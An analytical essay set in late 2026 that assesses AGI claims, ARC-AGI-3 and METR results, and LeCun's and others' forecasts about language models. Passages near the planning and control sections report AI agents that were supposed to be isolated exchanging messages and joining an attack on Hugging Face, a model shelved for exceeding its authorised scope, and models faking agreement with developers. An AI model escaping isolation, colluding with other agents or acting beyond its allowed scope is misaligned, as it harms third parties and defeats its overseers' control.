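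The score depends on efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize gave the games to about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among the people who finished each level. If the median is 40, a model that finishes the level in 80 actions has been less efficient. The comparison is fairly demanding because the median excludes people who gave up on the level.

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it sees and can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the second harness, which used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. The second run also cost less.

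OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3," meaning it had reached the top of the scale, and listed only its higher score, beside 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and the new model's 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

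OpenAI had already argued that the standard harness understated its models' ability. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to keep working out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

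The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but the 99.9% is probably the better measure of what Astra can do. People remember why they made their last move, and they would also play badly if they forgot everything except a few notes. OpenAI's features are available to any developer who uses the model, so this system did not exist only for the test. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra fell short of that requirement.

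Astra may have beaten the average person even with a score of 62.7%. OpenAI's staff estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. The comparison is rough because their estimate appears to cover the public games, while Astra's score comes from a separate, unpublished set. The 48% average is consistent with ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve every game, because individual testers may have wasted moves or given up on some.

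Astra's efficiency surprised ARC Prize. Before launching the games, its researchers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, even when a machine eventually won. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It took notes on each game in its own shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves.

ARC Prize still did not conclude that Astra was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet," according to The Next Web. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the test that a top score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real work lacks. Knoop was right that success at unfamiliar games is good evidence of one important ability but little evidence of many others.

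Astra's results on broader tests were less impressive. At launch it scored 61 on an index that the research firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. That was the same score as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its predecessor's equal score is a problem for the claim that Astra's breadth made it the first AGI.

### What the doubters point to

Marcus shares the demanding definition Hassabis gave at Davos and thinks no system is close to meeting it. LeCun objects to the word itself and has said that "the G in AGI is nonsense." He doesn't think anything could deserve the name, so his opinion on whether AGI has arrived is hard to use as evidence. But he does think machines can reach human level, and he gives specific evidence that they haven't.

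As evidence, he told Musk in November that robots can't match an eight-year-old and that no car can drive itself everywhere. The driving example is stronger. Most definitions of AGI cover only intellectual work, so a robot's clumsy hands don't show that AGI hasn't arrived. Driving takes almost no strength or dexterity, and a computer can already turn the wheel and press the brake. The hard part is understanding what is happening on the road, which is an intellectual task by any ordinary standard.

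One user replied that "superhuman self driving cars" were already carrying customers, according to NDTV. This answers a claim that computers can't drive, but it doesn't establish AGI, because those cars can't write a contract or prove a theorem. AGI Society raises the same problem about mathematics. Shortly after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Combining the best results of several systems can make AI look more general than any one of them is.

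### Five definitions and the evidence

The table compares five definitions of AGI with the evidence available in December 2026. The last column shows what the comparison means for forecasts that used each definition or a similar one.

| AGI means | Evidence in late 2026 | Has AGI arrived? | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than most people at written problems | Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis | Probably yes | Huang's of 2023 came true early; Li's is wrong if he meant this |
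| Better than people at most economically valuable work | Strong results on computer tasks, but much work is physical or depends on other people | No; disputed for computer work alone | Altman's stays open until January 2029; Amodei's of January 2025, a higher bar, stays open until January 2028 |
| Every human mental ability, including invention | A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis; models still don't learn continually as people do | No, though invention is now disputed | Ng's stands; Hassabis's and Marcus's are open; Musk's for 2026 is about to fail |
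| Physical skill as well | No robot like an eight-year-old and no car that drives anywhere | No | LeCun's two-year claim was right; his five-year claim is open |
| World growth of 10% a year | The International Monetary Fund forecast 3.1% for 2026 | No | Nadella gave no date |

The first definition is the only one that has probably been met. No skeptic is known to have used it for a dated forecast, but Huang did in 2023, and by that standard his forecast came true about two years early. He could have cited that definition to defend his September announcement but did not.

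The second row is harder to settle because OpenAI's charter gives no way to count work. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers professional tasks. OpenAI lists no human scores for comparison, so these results don't show whether Astra outperformed people. Companies adopt new tools slowly, so AI might be able to do some jobs that people still hold. But no available system could take over most building, nursing or cooking, which are large parts of the economy.

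In November Ethan Mollick, a favourable observer who studies how people use AI, stopped short of declaring Anthropic's newest model AGI, even for computer work. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. The model turned a small programmable keyboard into a working game console from a single prompt, without public instructions. Asked to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce its first newsletters. Mollick answered "almost," because the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He noted that his definition left out most actual jobs, in which computer work is only one part.

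The Riemann proof is the best evidence for the third row. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released it on 20 November, wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." The next day two organisations behind Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code long. There is little reason to doubt the result, though the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize.

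It is much less clear how inventive Claude was. Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the mathematics. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its Prize* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, believes no human yet fully understands the proof. Mathematicians can't judge how original its central ideas are until they understand it. If they find a new idea that changes the field, Hassabis will find it harder to argue that AI only answers questions people have set, although one such idea still wouldn't meet the rest of his definition.

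### Who moved the bar?

Optimists often accuse skeptics of choosing a new test whenever AI passes the old one. One user told LeCun in November that he sounded like someone in 2024 mocking ChatGPT for failing to count the letters in "strawberry." Skeptics accuse AI companies of lowering the standard until their products meet it. To help assess both charges, the table below compares what people said earlier with what they said in 2026.

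| Person | Earlier bar | Bar in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2023: match a cat and a dog before a human; clear a dinner table | Match a cat and an eight-year-old; drive anywhere | Almost none |
| Ng | 2024: any intellectual task, such as learning to drive or fly, or writing a thesis | Same definition, plus a work test at a computer | Test easier than the definition |
| Hassabis | January 2025: invention, reasoning, memory and planning | The same, plus elite physical skill | Higher |
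| Huang | 2023: test scores close to a normal person's | None given | Dropped |
| Altman | 2018 charter: most economically valuable work | "Irrelevant marketing term" | Dropped |
| Musk | 2024: smarter than the smartest human | Superintelligence is here, after one proof | Apparently lower |
| Amodei | 2023: an hour of educated conversation | Nobel-level research in several fields | Higher |

The charge that skeptics raise their standard for AGI as models improve mostly doesn't apply to LeCun. He was already using examples about cats and dinner tables in 2023, long before Astra, so he didn't choose them in response to models passing every other test. His standard includes physical skills that most definitions leave out, but it has stayed roughly the same.

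The charge of raising the standard for AGI fits Hassabis better. He added physical skill to his definition at Davos and a month later denied that the definition had ever changed. But by October he expected AGI sooner, so if he was raising the standard to protect a late forecast, he didn't keep it up for long. Ng made his standard harder to meet with his jungle-driving example and easier with his work test.

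ARC Prize describes its tests as measures of the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and it has replaced its test twice as models improved. Although this looks like changing the standard, ARC Prize announced in advance that passing the third test wouldn't be enough. The drawback is that no single result can settle whether AGI has arrived. On this view, it would have arrived only when nobody could design another test that ordinary people pass and machines fail.

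Among the people who expected AGI soon, Musk seems to have lowered the bar most. He defined digital superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything," and in September 2026 he still put it in the future. Two months later he announced that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post identified no model and gave no specific evidence. He was replying to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, and one proof can't show that AI is better than every human at everything. His 2025 forecast is about to fail, but it would count as a success if his announcement were accepted.

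Amodei's standard for AGI was low in 2023, but he has since committed himself to much harder ones, which makes his unresolved forecasts easier to disprove. Huang's standard was also low in 2023, so he can't fairly be accused of lowering it, though he can be faulted for no longer stating one.

OpenAI's case is more serious because Astra doesn't meet the definition of AGI in the company's own charter. OpenAI and Microsoft had also dropped the AGI clause from their contract, so Brockman could welcome the "AGI era" without an independent panel having to check the claim. He was speaking for himself, but he is OpenAI's president and could have used the charter's definition.

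Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, found a better way to prevent both kinds of cheating. They agreed on ten very different tasks and specified that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. AGI Society reports that Marcus cited this list again when he answered Huang in September, so he had kept at least this standard unchanged.

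## What the skeptics said language models could not do

Marcus and Brundage's list of tasks lets people check progress without first agreeing on what AGI means. LeCun never drew up such a list, but since 2022 he has made many claims about what LLMs can't do, most of which can be checked the same way. His record on these is worse than his record on dates. He was wrong about what a machine could learn from text, and mostly wrong about reasoning and planning. So far he has been right about household robots and about learning to drive. His boldest prediction, that people will stop using LLMs, can't be judged until 2028 at the earliest.

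In the table, "at once" means that his claim was about what LLMs could do when he spoke, or could ever do, so evidence could contradict it from that day on.

| Date | Claim | Where he made it | Falls due | Outcome, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | No machine will learn from text that an object moves with the table it sits on | Podcast | At once | Wrong |
| May 2023 | In five years "no one in their right mind" will use autoregressive LLMs | Talk at Northeastern University, from a listener's notes | May 2028 | Open; use is growing |
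| January 2024 | The LLM approach "is saturating" | Davos panel | At once | Wrong about ability; arguable about text |
| January 2024 | Generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data | Lecture slide | At once | Wrong about making video; open for robots |
| March 2024 | LLMs "certainly can't plan" and can't really reason | Podcast | At once | Wrong in software and mathematics |
| March 2024 | LLMs can't learn to drive in 20 hours, or to fill a dishwasher in one go | Podcast | At once | Right so far |
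| January 2025 | LLMs have three to five years left as the central part of AI systems | Davos town hall | January 2028 to January 2030 | Open |
| January 2025 | Nobody can fully control LLMs, but they aren't smart enough to be very dangerous | Davos town hall | At once | First half right so far; second half looks wrong |

### The cup on the table

LeCun made the first claim ten months before ChatGPT appeared. In *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Anyone can see that the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, and he concluded that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

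The first version of ChatGPT, which was trained on text, could already answer questions of this kind. The transcript of LeCun's example is now online, so a model might have memorized the answer. But current models also handle versions that nobody is likely to have written down, such as a mug on a tray on a trolley in a moving lift.

LeCun was probably right that people rarely explain what happens to things on a table when it moves, but much writing depends on readers knowing it. In a novel, someone bumps a table and the wine spills. A removal company tells customers to clear their desks before the van arrives. A model that predicts the next word in thousands of such passages will do better if it learns how objects on tables behave.

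He was wrong in 2022 when he said the information was missing from text. He could correctly reply that describing a moving cup is much easier than carrying one, which is why robots are a better test of his views.

### Planning before speaking

LeCun made a broader case in March 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that intelligence requires understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning, and that LLMs could do none of these, or only "in a very primitive way." He was most definite about planning. He said his thinking about a mathematical idea is much the same whether he then expresses it in French or English. An LLM, he argued, has no such stage of thought and produces "one word after the other instinctively."

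A year later, Anthropic's researchers looked inside a fairly small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found something like the stage LeCun thought was missing. They reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented "rabbit" as the end of the second line before it began that line. When they suppressed that idea, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit." The model also used some of the same internal features for the idea of smallness in English, French and Chinese, which is close to what LeCun describes in himself.

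Agents have since carried out much larger plans than choosing a rhyme. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face, after some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. LeCun might call this trial and error on a huge scale, and some of it surely was, but the agents also divided up the work and shared what failed, as people do when they carry out a plan.

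### Mathematics, and the experts who were also surprised

LeCun's slides for his March 2024 Harvard lecture also listed mathematics among the things LLMs are not good for, along with reasoning, planning and using tools. This was a fair description of the models available then, which often got long sums wrong.

What the skeptics said language models could not do went out of date quickly. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems between them. The errors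 may have lowered the early models' scores a little, but they can't explain most of the rise.

The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games also rose, from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. LeCun made no forecast about puzzles like these. When he was asked in 2022 about an earlier test by François Chollet, who created the ARC series, he said it was outside his "radar screen."

Many other experts underestimated the pace too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert still expects AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

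Those dates come with two conditions. The institute's definition is demanding, since AI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability of that was 80%. A typical expert therefore gives AGI by 2050 a probability of roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

although multiplying a panel's medians like this is only approximate. Experts whom test scores keep surprising in the same direction have some reason to bring the date forward. How far depends on whether high scores lead to the ability to do whole jobs, which is much of what they and the optimists disagree about.

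### How small errors add up

LeCun also had a mathematical argument that LLMs could never become reliable. *Objective-Driven AI*, a viewer's notes on his keynote at MIT in July 2023, gives the formula. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is entirely right is

*P*(*n*) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With a 1% error rate per token, a 100-token answer is entirely correct about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. Karpathy's point about reliability rests on the same calculation. LeCun concluded that answers drift from the truth exponentially as they get longer. According to *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), he told an audience two months earlier that the problem was "not fixable with current architecture."

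The algebra is correct, but it applies only if one wrong token permanently ruins the answer. If a model corrects nine of every ten mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it has the same 37% chance of getting a 1,000-token answer right that it previously had with 100 tokens. Models trained to reason at length often correct themselves by abandoning an approach when it leads to a contradiction and starting again.

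Tools can catch many of the remaining errors. The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of code. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake that nobody could repair, the whole proof would be right with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^17,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁷ (here *e* is the constant 2.718…),

or about one in 24 million. It passed because Lean rejects a faulty line, and the mathematician or the model can then rewrite it. LeCun might say that Lean deserves the credit, and the Northeastern notes do suggest that he was talking about LLMs by themselves. But few people who need a correct answer use an LLM by itself if they can give it a way to check its work.

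The formula also assumes that each token is either right or wrong, but there are many ways to write a correct proof or a good letter, and choosing "therefore" over "so" is not an error.

### What METR's measurements show about errors

METR's time horizons provide a rough test of whether error rates have stayed high. METR rates tasks, mostly in software, by how long skilled people need for them. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If each minute of human work counts as one step, a model with a horizon of *h* minutes has an error rate per step, *e*, that satisfies (1 − *e*)ʰ = 0.5.

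| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Implied error per minute of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 1.15% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 0.32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 0.22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 0.10% |

METR published the first four horizons in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Two months later it changed its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, too little to affect the comparison. A minute is an arbitrary step, and models don't work through a task minute by minute as people do, so the trend matters more than any single rate. The error rate per minute fell nearly 200-fold in three years, while the leading models still produced one token at a time.

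The same data can test whether one constant error rate fits at all. If it did, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time would be a fixed fraction of its 50% horizon:

ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. If its error rate were constant, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The model therefore failed on short tasks more often than its success on long ones would predict.

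One explanation is that the model recovered from many of its mistakes on the long tasks. But the same pattern could appear without any self-correction if some tasks suited it much better than others. Suppose it makes an error in 0.1% of minutes on 70% of tasks, and in 3% of minutes on the other 30%. Without correcting any errors, it would then succeed on 81% of 27-minute tasks and 52% of 289-minute tasks, very close to what METR found. The measurements therefore rule out a single error rate for every task, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from self-correction.

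METR's results also give LeCun some support on reliability. Although Claude Opus 4.5 could reportedly do nearly five hours of work, it failed one time in five on tasks of less than half an hour. But reliability is also improving. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, was doubling about every 4.2 months.

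METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In May 2026 it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least that long. Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear goals and definite scoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Mistakes do build up in long jobs, and someone often has to step in, but these mistakes haven't limited LLMs to short jobs.

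### "Nobody in their right mind"

LeCun has forecast the end of LLMs at least three times in almost the same words. In May 2023 he gave them five years, according to the listener's notes from Northeastern. At Davos in January 2024, he set no date and said only that people would drop them once world models worked, according to a transcript, the World Economic Forum's *The Expanding Universe of Generative Models*. At Davos a year later, he gave the approach "probably three to five years", according to the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*.

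The last possible date in LeCun's forecast moved from May 2028 to January 2030, a 20-month delay between forecasts made 20 months apart. Musk's date for superhuman AI slipped in much the same way. LeCun also made the later forecast easier to meet. AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying that nobody would use LLMs "at least not as the central component of an AI system," so the forecast would still hold if people used them as a less central component.

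LLMs were still the central component of the leading AI systems in late 2026, and sales were growing quickly. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. The industry could still turn to a better method, as it turned to LLMs a few years earlier. But the replacement LeCun predicted has to arrive soon to meet his deadline, and he no longer sounds sure that it will. In April he told Brown University (2026) that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. Five years from that interview is more than a year after his last deadline for LLMs, though he hasn't contradicted himself, because a world model wouldn't have to be human-level to replace them.

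Judging LeCun's forecast also requires a definition of "central". A robot that plans with a world model and uses an LLM only to talk would support his forecast, but an LLM that makes the plans and checks them in a simulator would not. LeCun has never said how to tell the two cases apart, so he may well claim he was right in both.

At the 2024 panel, LeCun also said there was "no question" that the LLM approach was saturating for lack of fresh text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many tests grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. LeCun could argue, perhaps correctly, that much of this came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, not from more text. But the resulting systems were still LLMs, and he had expected progress to need a new architecture.

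Other speakers on that panel forecast the next two years more accurately. Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern LLMs, thought progress would continue at the same pace or accelerate. Andrew Ng pointed out that people are also bad at multiplying large numbers in their heads, and said a model would do much better with the equivalent of pencil and paper. Eight months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through problems at length before answering. Ng also described agents that would do research on their own for half an hour, but admitted that this was "not totally working right now."

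Ng expects AGI decades later than LeCun does, but he more accurately predicted what LLMs would soon be able to do, so AGI dates alone are not enough to judge a forecaster.

### From Sora to robots

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington on 24 January, LeCun (2024) claimed on a slide that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data. Three weeks later OpenAI presented Sora, which generated video clips of up to a minute from written descriptions. If LeCun's claim meant that computers couldn't generate convincing video, Sora showed that it was wrong.

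LeCun still used the same line at Harvard in late March, after Sora had appeared. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* quotes his objection that generating pixels to model the world "for action" is wasteful and bound to fail. On the podcast that March, he said his team at Meta had tried for about ten years to train networks to fill in hidden parts of images or video, hoping the networks would learn something useful for other tasks, such as recognising objects. He called the result "a complete failure."

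A robot that learned to do housework mainly by predicting video would prove him wrong even by his own account, though an attractive clip would not. No robot appears to have done this yet.

### Hard to control, but not smart?

LeCun's best call may be his warning that LLMs are unsafe, which has little to do with timelines. At Davos in January 2025, an audience member asked him about experiments in which LLMs seemed to fake agreement with their developers' aims. He answered that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe" because nobody can control them directly. Developers can only train them to behave, and the training may fail in situations it didn't cover. That September he told a New York University seminar that LLMs "are not controllable," according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

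Events in 2026 support him. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, and in September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These cases show that the developers had not achieved control, though they don't prove that control is impossible.

LeCun had added, however, that this was "not particularly dangerous" because LLMs weren't particularly smart. OpenAI now rates Astra's cyber capability "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. LeCun's reassurance failed for the same reason as his claims about planning, because he underestimated what LLMs could do.

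### Did he concede anything in 2026?

By 2026 LeCun accepted that LLMs are strong in code, mathematics and law, where language supports the reasoning. He already held this view about code in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release. The Northeastern notes from that month list code generation among the good uses of LLMs and add that software engineering "will be revolutionized." People who call him a blanket skeptic tend to leave out this excellent forecast.

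He had also conceded as early as March 2024 that LLMs could pass the bar exam, though he was contrasting this with driving and housework. By January 2025 he was adding that AI systems could solve equations, and he explained both successes by saying that language, being made of discrete symbols, is simpler than the physical world.

He changed his position on mathematics. In March 2024 he had listed it, along with reasoning and planning, as something LLMs were bad at. He can no longer maintain the general claim that LLMs don't reason, unless a long and original proof requires no reasoning. His 2026 position is therefore a narrower version of his 2024 one, although he hasn't presented it as a retreat.

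The narrower version still matters. If LLMs do best where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, as in software, much of the world's work will remain difficult for them, including some done at a computer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

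### Driving, dishwashers and learning on the job

LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up best. In 2022 he used the example of driving beside a cliff to explain why people can learn to drive with only about 20 hours of practice. Beginners already know that the car will fall if it leaves the road there, so they don't have to try it. A simple trial-and-error program with no model of the world would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times to learn that it should stay on the road, and many more times to learn how.

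Developers compensate for this with simulators, maps and enormous records of human driving, and no company appears to have shown a car that learned to drive from anything close to 20 hours of practice. The teenager's 17 years of earlier experience no longer explain the gap so easily, because a general model in 2026 has read most of what people have written about driving and seen a great deal of video. It still can't take a few lessons and pass a driving test.

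Household robots have improved more than LeCun's comparison with a cat suggests. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had never trained, though it still made mistakes. That October, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot that a human operator could guide remotely through chores it hadn't learned. When LeCun's critics on X replied to him in November 2026, they cited self-driving cars. LeCun says any ten-year-old can fill a dishwasher in an unfamiliar home after watching someone do it once, and none of the critics is reported to have named a robot that could do the same.

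Physical Intelligence built its robot by starting with a model that had learned from images and text and training it further to produce movements. In March 2024, Lex Fridman had asked LeCun whether an LLM might already understand driving and dishwashers and merely lack a way to handle visual data. "The short answer is no," LeCun replied, and he described the existing ways of giving LLMs vision as "hacks." If a robot built from a language model learns to do housework competently, LeCun will have been wrong about what such models can do as well as about the timing.

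Language models are also still weak at learning on the job, which Hassabis and Ng both named as a gap. Developers now give agents files and notes that carry over between sessions, but rereading notes is different from getting better with practice.

At Davos in 2024, Gomez worried that developers would also run out of people who could improve a model once it knew more than a doctoral student. In mathematics, developers got around this by using problems whose solutions a computer can check, so a model can practise without a better mathematician to mark its work. Nobody has an equally easy way to check whether a robot has cleaned a kitchen properly or whether a new manager has handled a quarrel well.

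## What three years without AGI can show

The skeptics' forecasts about language models were poor, but by most definitions AGI had not arrived by December 2026. If Huang and Brockman are wrong to say it has, the result favors people who expected a long wait, because they thought this outcome more likely than the leaders who expected AGI soon did. The size of the advantage depends on how much more likely they thought it was.

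### Scoring a forecast

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out to grade weather forecasters without tempting them to say things they didn't believe. The Brier score, in its usual modern form, is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome:

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so lower is better. Brier's own version added the gap for rain to the gap for no rain, which doubles every score.

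The score rewards honesty, but only on average. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and announces *p*, the score to expect is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 26% and says so can expect a score of 0.19, while rounding down to zero raises that to 0.26. On a single question, though, the person who rounded down gets a perfect score whenever the event fails to happen. Brier warned forecasters that they would fool nobody but themselves by putting down only zeros and ones. He could check this because the Weather Bureau had a long series of forecasts to compare with the weather. AGI will arrive at most once.

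The calculation below needs two other measures. One is survival probability, the chance, according to a forecast, that AGI will not have arrived by a certain date. If a forecaster thinks AGI has a 26% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, the survival probability for that date is 74%.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed outcome was under one view than under a rival view. Kass and Raftery (1995) explain in *Bayes Factors* that multiplying your earlier odds between the two views by this ratio gives the odds you should hold now. If you thought the views equally likely and the ratio is 2, you should now favor the first by 2 to 1. They describe a ratio between 1 and 3.2 as "not worth more than a bare mention," one between 3.2 and 10 as substantial, and one between 10 and 100 as strong.

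### Three imaginary forecasters

Imagine three people at the start of 2024 whose median waits for AGI are 2, 7 and 30 years. These medians are illustrative and belong to no named person. Each of the three thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that begins without it, about 29%, 9% and 2% respectively. With a median wait of *m* years, the survival probability halves every *m* years, so after three years it is

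2^(−3/*m*).

| Median wait | Survival probability, end of 2026 | Brier score for "AGI by the end of 2026" | How far the 30-year view beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.35 | 0.42 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 7 years | 0.74 | 0.07 | 1.26 to 1 |
| 30 years | 0.93 | 0.0045 | – |

The last column divides 0.93 by each of the other survival probabilities. Someone who began 2024 giving the 30-year and 2-year views 50% each should now give the 30-year view about 73%. If the alternative was the 7-year view, the 30-year view should have risen only to 56%. Both ratios fall in the range that Kass and Raftery call hardly worth mentioning.

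The Brier scores make the 30-year forecast look much better than the likelihood ratio does. Both scores are close to zero, because both forecasters thought AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2026. The 7-year score is about 15 times the 30-year score, but this does not mean the 30-year forecaster was 15 times as accurate. The likelihood ratio is the better guide to which forecaster to believe.

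Further years without AGI would add evidence slowly. The 30-year view's lead over the 2-year view would pass 3.2 to 1 in the summer of 2027, but its lead over the 7-year view wouldn't reach that ratio until 2039.

Some forecasters did state probabilities, but three years without AGI do little to distinguish their forecasts from the long view. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2023 Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI, gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. With a constant yearly chance, that implies a median wait of roughly 15 years and a 13% chance of AGI between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026. The absence of AGI over those three years is only 1.07 times as likely under the 30-year view as under this forecast.

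These figures all assume a constant yearly chance of AGI, but few people think about AGI that way. A forecaster with a 7-year median might expect it between 2029 and 2032 and rule out anything sooner. The survival probability for the end of 2026 is then 1, compared with 0.93 for the 30-year view, so three years without AGI slightly favor the shorter forecast. A forecaster with a 2-year median who put all the probability on 2025 and 2026 has a survival probability of zero, so reaching the end of 2026 without AGI rules that forecast out. Another forecaster with the same median might have put half the probability on the first two years and spread the rest evenly over the next 18. The survival probability is then 47%, and the ratio favoring the 30-year view falls from 2.6 to 2.0.

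People do make forecasts as narrow as the one confined to 2025 and 2026. In 2025 David Patterson said there was "zero chance" that AGI, which he defined as AI able to do all jobs, would not arrive by the end of 2026, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. The better-known leaders mostly gave later dates. The range Amodei forecast in January 2025 begins in January 2027. Of the ranges Hassabis has given with a definite start, the earliest begins a year after that. Taken literally, neither man's forecast has AGI arriving by now, so its absence is not evidence against them.

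### Was it a cheap win?

The skeptics contradicted people who seemed better informed. Musk, Altman and Amodei ran laboratories, saw models before the public did and had persuaded investors to spend enormous sums in the expectation of rapid progress. LeCun disagreed with them publicly while his own employer was building the same kind of system. If AGI had arrived in 2025, people would have kept quoting his "certainly not next year" against him.

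Victor Taelin, a programmer who expected AGI sooner, offered in 2024 to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have it by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marks his prediction false. The 2-year forecaster gave AGI a 65% chance of arriving before the end of 2026. Yet the skeptics were right on every date that passed, which made them a better guide than Musk for a student choosing a degree in 2024. Brad Smith was right about his 12 months, and LeCun was right about 2025 and, by his own standard, about the two years to November 2026.

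But someone who knew nothing about AI could have done equally well. Researchers named the field at a workshop in 1956. Anyone who had predicted every December since then that AGI would not arrive the following year would have been right nearly 70 times in a row. They would also make the same prediction in the December before AGI arrived, and be wrong. Over almost any short period, a forecast of "not yet" turns out to be correct whether or not the forecaster has a good reason for it.

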